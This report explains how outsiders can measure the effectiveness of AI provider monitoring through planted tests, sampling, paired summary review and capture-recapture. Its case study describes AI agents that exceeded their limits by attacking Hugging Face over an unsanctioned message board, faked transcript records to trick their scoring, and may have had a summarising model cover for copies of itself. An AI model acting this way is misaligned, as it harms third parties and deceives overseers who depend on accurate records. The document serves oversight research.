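If the miss rate m is about 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 tests is 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of tests with no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
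|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit holds only for harms like the planted ones. Testing the overseer on 300 fraudulent love letters does not measure how often it would miss an agent that deletes files. If the tester divides the 300 tests among ten harms, each harm gets 30 tests and the limit for each is 9.5%. If the 300 tests are reworded versions of ten scripts, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests, for which the limit is 26%.

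The tester should submit each case where a user would, not directly to the classifier. For months, Anthropic's biological-risk classifier did not run on contractors' conversations. A test of the classifier alone could have gone perfectly during that time, but a dangerous test request sent from a contractor's account would have come back without a label.

The test should also continue until a reviewer reaches a decision. Suppose software flags 270 of 300 planted cases, reviewers open 243 of those in time, and they judge 219 correctly. Each step works about 90% of the time, but the whole system catches only 73% of the cases. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, but someone else has to keep a list so that reviewers don't report an invented attacker to the police.

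Testers who try to beat the system will find more faults than those who write typical cases. METR (2026) describes such an exercise against Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, which found several new vulnerabilities and produced examples of covert attacks for later tests. A provider that uses such examples to improve its monitor needs to hold some back for testing, because a good score on familiar cases is weak evidence that the monitor will catch new ones.

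### Reading unflagged conversations at random

Random reading can find harms that nobody thought to plant, but it works badly when they are rare. Suppose reviewers take 100 hours to read 3,000 of the hypothetical service's unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. The shortcut gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the harmful share, so about 1,000 of the nearly one million unflagged conversations each day could still be harmful.

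That limit is ten times the 100 harmful conversations the service actually has. If its software missed 50 of them, a sample of 3,000 conversations would contain 0.15 missed ones on average, and the reviewers would have an 86% chance of finding none. To lower the limit to 50 a day, they would have to read 60,000 conversations and find no harmful ones, which would take 2,000 hours.

Reviewers will usually find more harm with the same 3,000 readings if they use a third of them on conversations that scored just below the threshold. The next table uses the earlier invented results for a threshold of 0.80.

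| Score | Unflagged conversations | Read | Harmful ones found | Estimated total | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 8,019 | 1,000 | 3 | 24 | About 60 |
| Below 0.50 | 989,911 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | About 1,480 |

The first row helps the overseer decide whether to lower the threshold. The drawback is more doubt about harms the classifier doesn't recognise at all, like the image that allegedly scored 0% in the Raine case. With only 2,000 readings below 0.50, up to about 1,480 conversations a day with such harms could go unnoticed, compared with about 1,000 when reviewers choose all 3,000 readings at random.

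Sumers and colleagues object that having people read unflagged traffic is impractical at scale and raises privacy concerns, since nothing suggests the users did anything wrong. Reading a random sample is easier to justify for common problems. Sharma and colleagues found mild potential for each kind of disempowerment in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations, so a sample of 3,000 conversations would contain roughly 40 to 60 examples of each.

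### Judging the same case twice

Paired review measures how much the reduced record loses. One reviewer judges a case from the reduced record, another judges it from the full text, and neither sees the other's verdict. If they disagree, a third person works out why. The sample needs many cases that are probably harmful, such as confirmed flags and planted conversations, because a random sample would contain almost none.

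Suppose the full-text reviewers judge 100 of 400 cases harmful, and those who see only the summaries recognise 78 of the 100. The 22 they miss might be divided as follows.

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The summary left out the harmful part | 11 | Ask the summarising model about that harm |
| The summary described it too mildly | 5 | Require specific wording |
| The summary lost the order of events | 2 | Ask what happened after each instruction |
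| The reviewer overlooked a clear warning | 3 | Train reviewers or give them fewer cases |
| The full-text reviewer was wrong | 1 | Correct the verdict |

After the correction, the summaries revealed 78 of 99 harmful cases, or 79%. Better summaries could have helped with 18 of the 21 real misses, but not with the three that the reviewer overlooked. The overseer can't use this sample to estimate the precision of flags in ordinary traffic, because a quarter of the cases are harmful.

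The staff who checked summaries against the original conversations for Sumers and colleagues had an easier task than an overseer who reads only the summaries. Someone who has just read about a fraud may recognize it in a vague sentence that would mean nothing to a person who hasn't seen the original.

Full-text reviewers also make mistakes, so two of them should read some of the same conversations. If they disagree on 6% of cases, and a reviewer who reads only the summary disagrees with a full-text reviewer on 8%, the summary adds very little disagreement.

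An AI agent's transcript may be false. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that overseers should treat transcripts as untrusted when the agent might be an adversary, and protect the systems that record them as carefully as other critical security systems. A paired review of an agent should therefore also use logs from machines that the agent can't alter.

### Estimating the total from two channels

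Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. An overseer can use the same method, called capture-recapture, with two ways of finding harm.

Suppose in one month alarms find 60 confirmed cases, user reports find 40, and 24 cases are in both groups. The alarms found 24 of the 40 reported cases, or 60%. If they also find 60% of all cases, then there were 100 cases in total.

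total = (found by alarms × found by reports) ÷ found by both = 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The two channels together found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different cases, so they missed 24. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total from about 80 to 120.

The calculation assumes that cases users report are no more likely than other cases to set off an alarm. This is often false, because blatant cases tend to both prompt user reports and set off alarms. The next table shows a month with the same figures of 60, 40 and 24 but a different true total.

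| Type of case | True number | Found by alarms | Found by reports | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 50 |
| Subtle | 75 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 75 |
| All together | 125 | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 |

The two channels missed 49 cases, not 24. Estimating blatant and subtle cases separately gives the right total, if someone can tell them apart. But if the month also had 200 romance frauds that set off no alarm and that no victim reported, every other number in the table would stay the same, so an estimate from alarms and reports is usually a minimum.

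The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the provider closes some accounts as soon as an alarm goes off, and this prevents users from reporting 12 of the 24 shared cases. Users would then report 28 cases, 12 of them shared, and the estimate would rise to 140. Removing account numbers from reports can also raise the estimate, because the overseer may not recognise that a report and an alarm concern the same case.

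### Trial runs on public conversations

In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, the groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR could not read any of the conversations they studied, so Anthropic first ran each group's questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The researchers compared Claude's answers with the actual chats and could revise their questions one last time before Anthropic used them on Claude's traffic.

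Some questions that had worked well then produced misleading categories. Anthropic explains that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Suppose the question is whether the assistant refused a request. In a collection full of stories, most refusals might concern explicit scenes, and Claude would recognise them. In office work, Claude might also mistake a program's "permission denied" message for a refusal.

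| | Share of the public chats | Share of the real traffic | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| Work | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | 5.6% | 16.4% | |

In this invented example, the error rate nearly triples even though Claude answers each kind of chat as well as before. A researcher who had measured the error rate for each kind separately, and knew the mix of kinds in real traffic, could have predicted the increase. The researcher couldn't do this for a kind of conversation that the public collection lacks.

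The Oxford question whose results Anthropic withdrew over suspected faulty wording had been through the same trial. Staff presumably couldn't confirm the suspicion, because even they don't see the underlying conversations when they use the tool for research, according to Anthropic's published appendix. They noticed the problem while reviewing the clusters, and could easily have missed wrong answers that sounded plausible.

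METR checked one of its measures against facts from outside the chats. Claude estimated how long each coding task would have taken without AI, and METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which is encouraging. But the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were twice as long, and METR would then greatly overstate how much time the agents save.

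### Consenting users, invented chats and cleared auditors

A provider could ask some users for permission to let auditors read their conversations. In the pilot, METR's sample came from Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, though METR still saw only clusters and tallies. Agreeing to that use is different from agreeing to let a stranger read the text, so an audit would need separate consent.

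Volunteers are a reasonable group for studying bad advice, since someone who asks about painkillers has no reason to hide the question. But a man defrauding a widow would not volunteer. Many users who believe that someone is watching them probably wouldn't either, and they are among the people most at risk from a chatbot that confirms delusions.

Using invented chats requires nobody's consent, and whoever writes them knows the right answers. They are most useful for comparing two versions of a summariser, because both can summarise the same conversations. However, invented chats may make either version look better than it is. For example, a model asked to write a fraudster's conversation may state the plan in the first message, while a real fraudster might reveal it over three weeks.

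The other substitute is a small group of auditors with legal permission to read real conversations, who publish only their findings. At two minutes per conversation, one auditor could read the full texts for the 400-case paired review in less than two days. Reading these cases affects far fewer users than random reading on the scale needed to find rare harms.

Providers have begun to let such teams in, though not specifically to read customers' chats. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" to assess its models and safety practices. The team has six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can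 remove information in categories agreed in advance, including customer data. METR may say whether it considers a removal justified.

Readers of an audit may still see little of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This should be less of a problem for an audit of summaries, because auditors can publish a count such as "78 of 99" without revealing anything about a customer.

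### What METR needed to see at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

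They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

The first sets of transcripts, about 285 in all, were badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The investigators tested this selection by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

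OpenAI then supplied a larger set, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. If those six count as found, there was one failure in 100, which puts the upper limit on missing authors at 4.7%. Like capture-recapture, the test used one record to check the coverage of another. Without the board, nobody outside OpenAI could have measured how much the first selection left out.

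The investigators had to rely on summaries because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the analysis, and the investigators say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI. But the summaries misled them more than once. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", and the model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents involved were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators could not rule out that the model was covering for those copies.

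The early summaries also missed the faked records. Agents trying to fool the software they thought would score their work had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators' first search for deception missed these fakes, but a later search for tampering found them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases found were small, obvious tests, though more skilful fakes would have been harder to notice.

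Summaries alone would probably have shown that a large group of agents attacked Hugging Face, and roughly when, but they would have been poor evidence of the motive. A list of actions would have shown agents downloading private datasets, which looks like a search for answers to the test. But the investigators concluded from the agents' reasoning that most were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Even a perfect summary of the first 285 transcripts could not have described the activity missing from those transcripts.

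### Figures to ask for

Every other figure depends on how much of the traffic the monitor reads. If it catches 90% of the harmful cases it reads but reads only 70% of the traffic, it catches about 63% of all harmful cases. The share of traffic read was one of the main things Rein and Kaufman (2026) tried to estimate during the three weeks of testing described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

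An outsider who can't read the conversations should ask the provider for these figures, with the date of each test:

- **Coverage:** the share of conversations that each check reads, and which products and customers it leaves out.
- **Planted cases:** for each harm, how many cases testers planted, how many the system missed, and at which step.
- **Random reading:** how many unflagged conversations people read, how they chose them, and how many were harmful.
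- **Paired review:** the share of harmful cases that reviewers recognised from the reduced record, and the causes of the misses.
- **Overlap:** how many confirmed cases came from alarms only, from reports only, and from both, separately for each harm.
- **Flags:** how many there were, how many people read in time, and how many of those were right.
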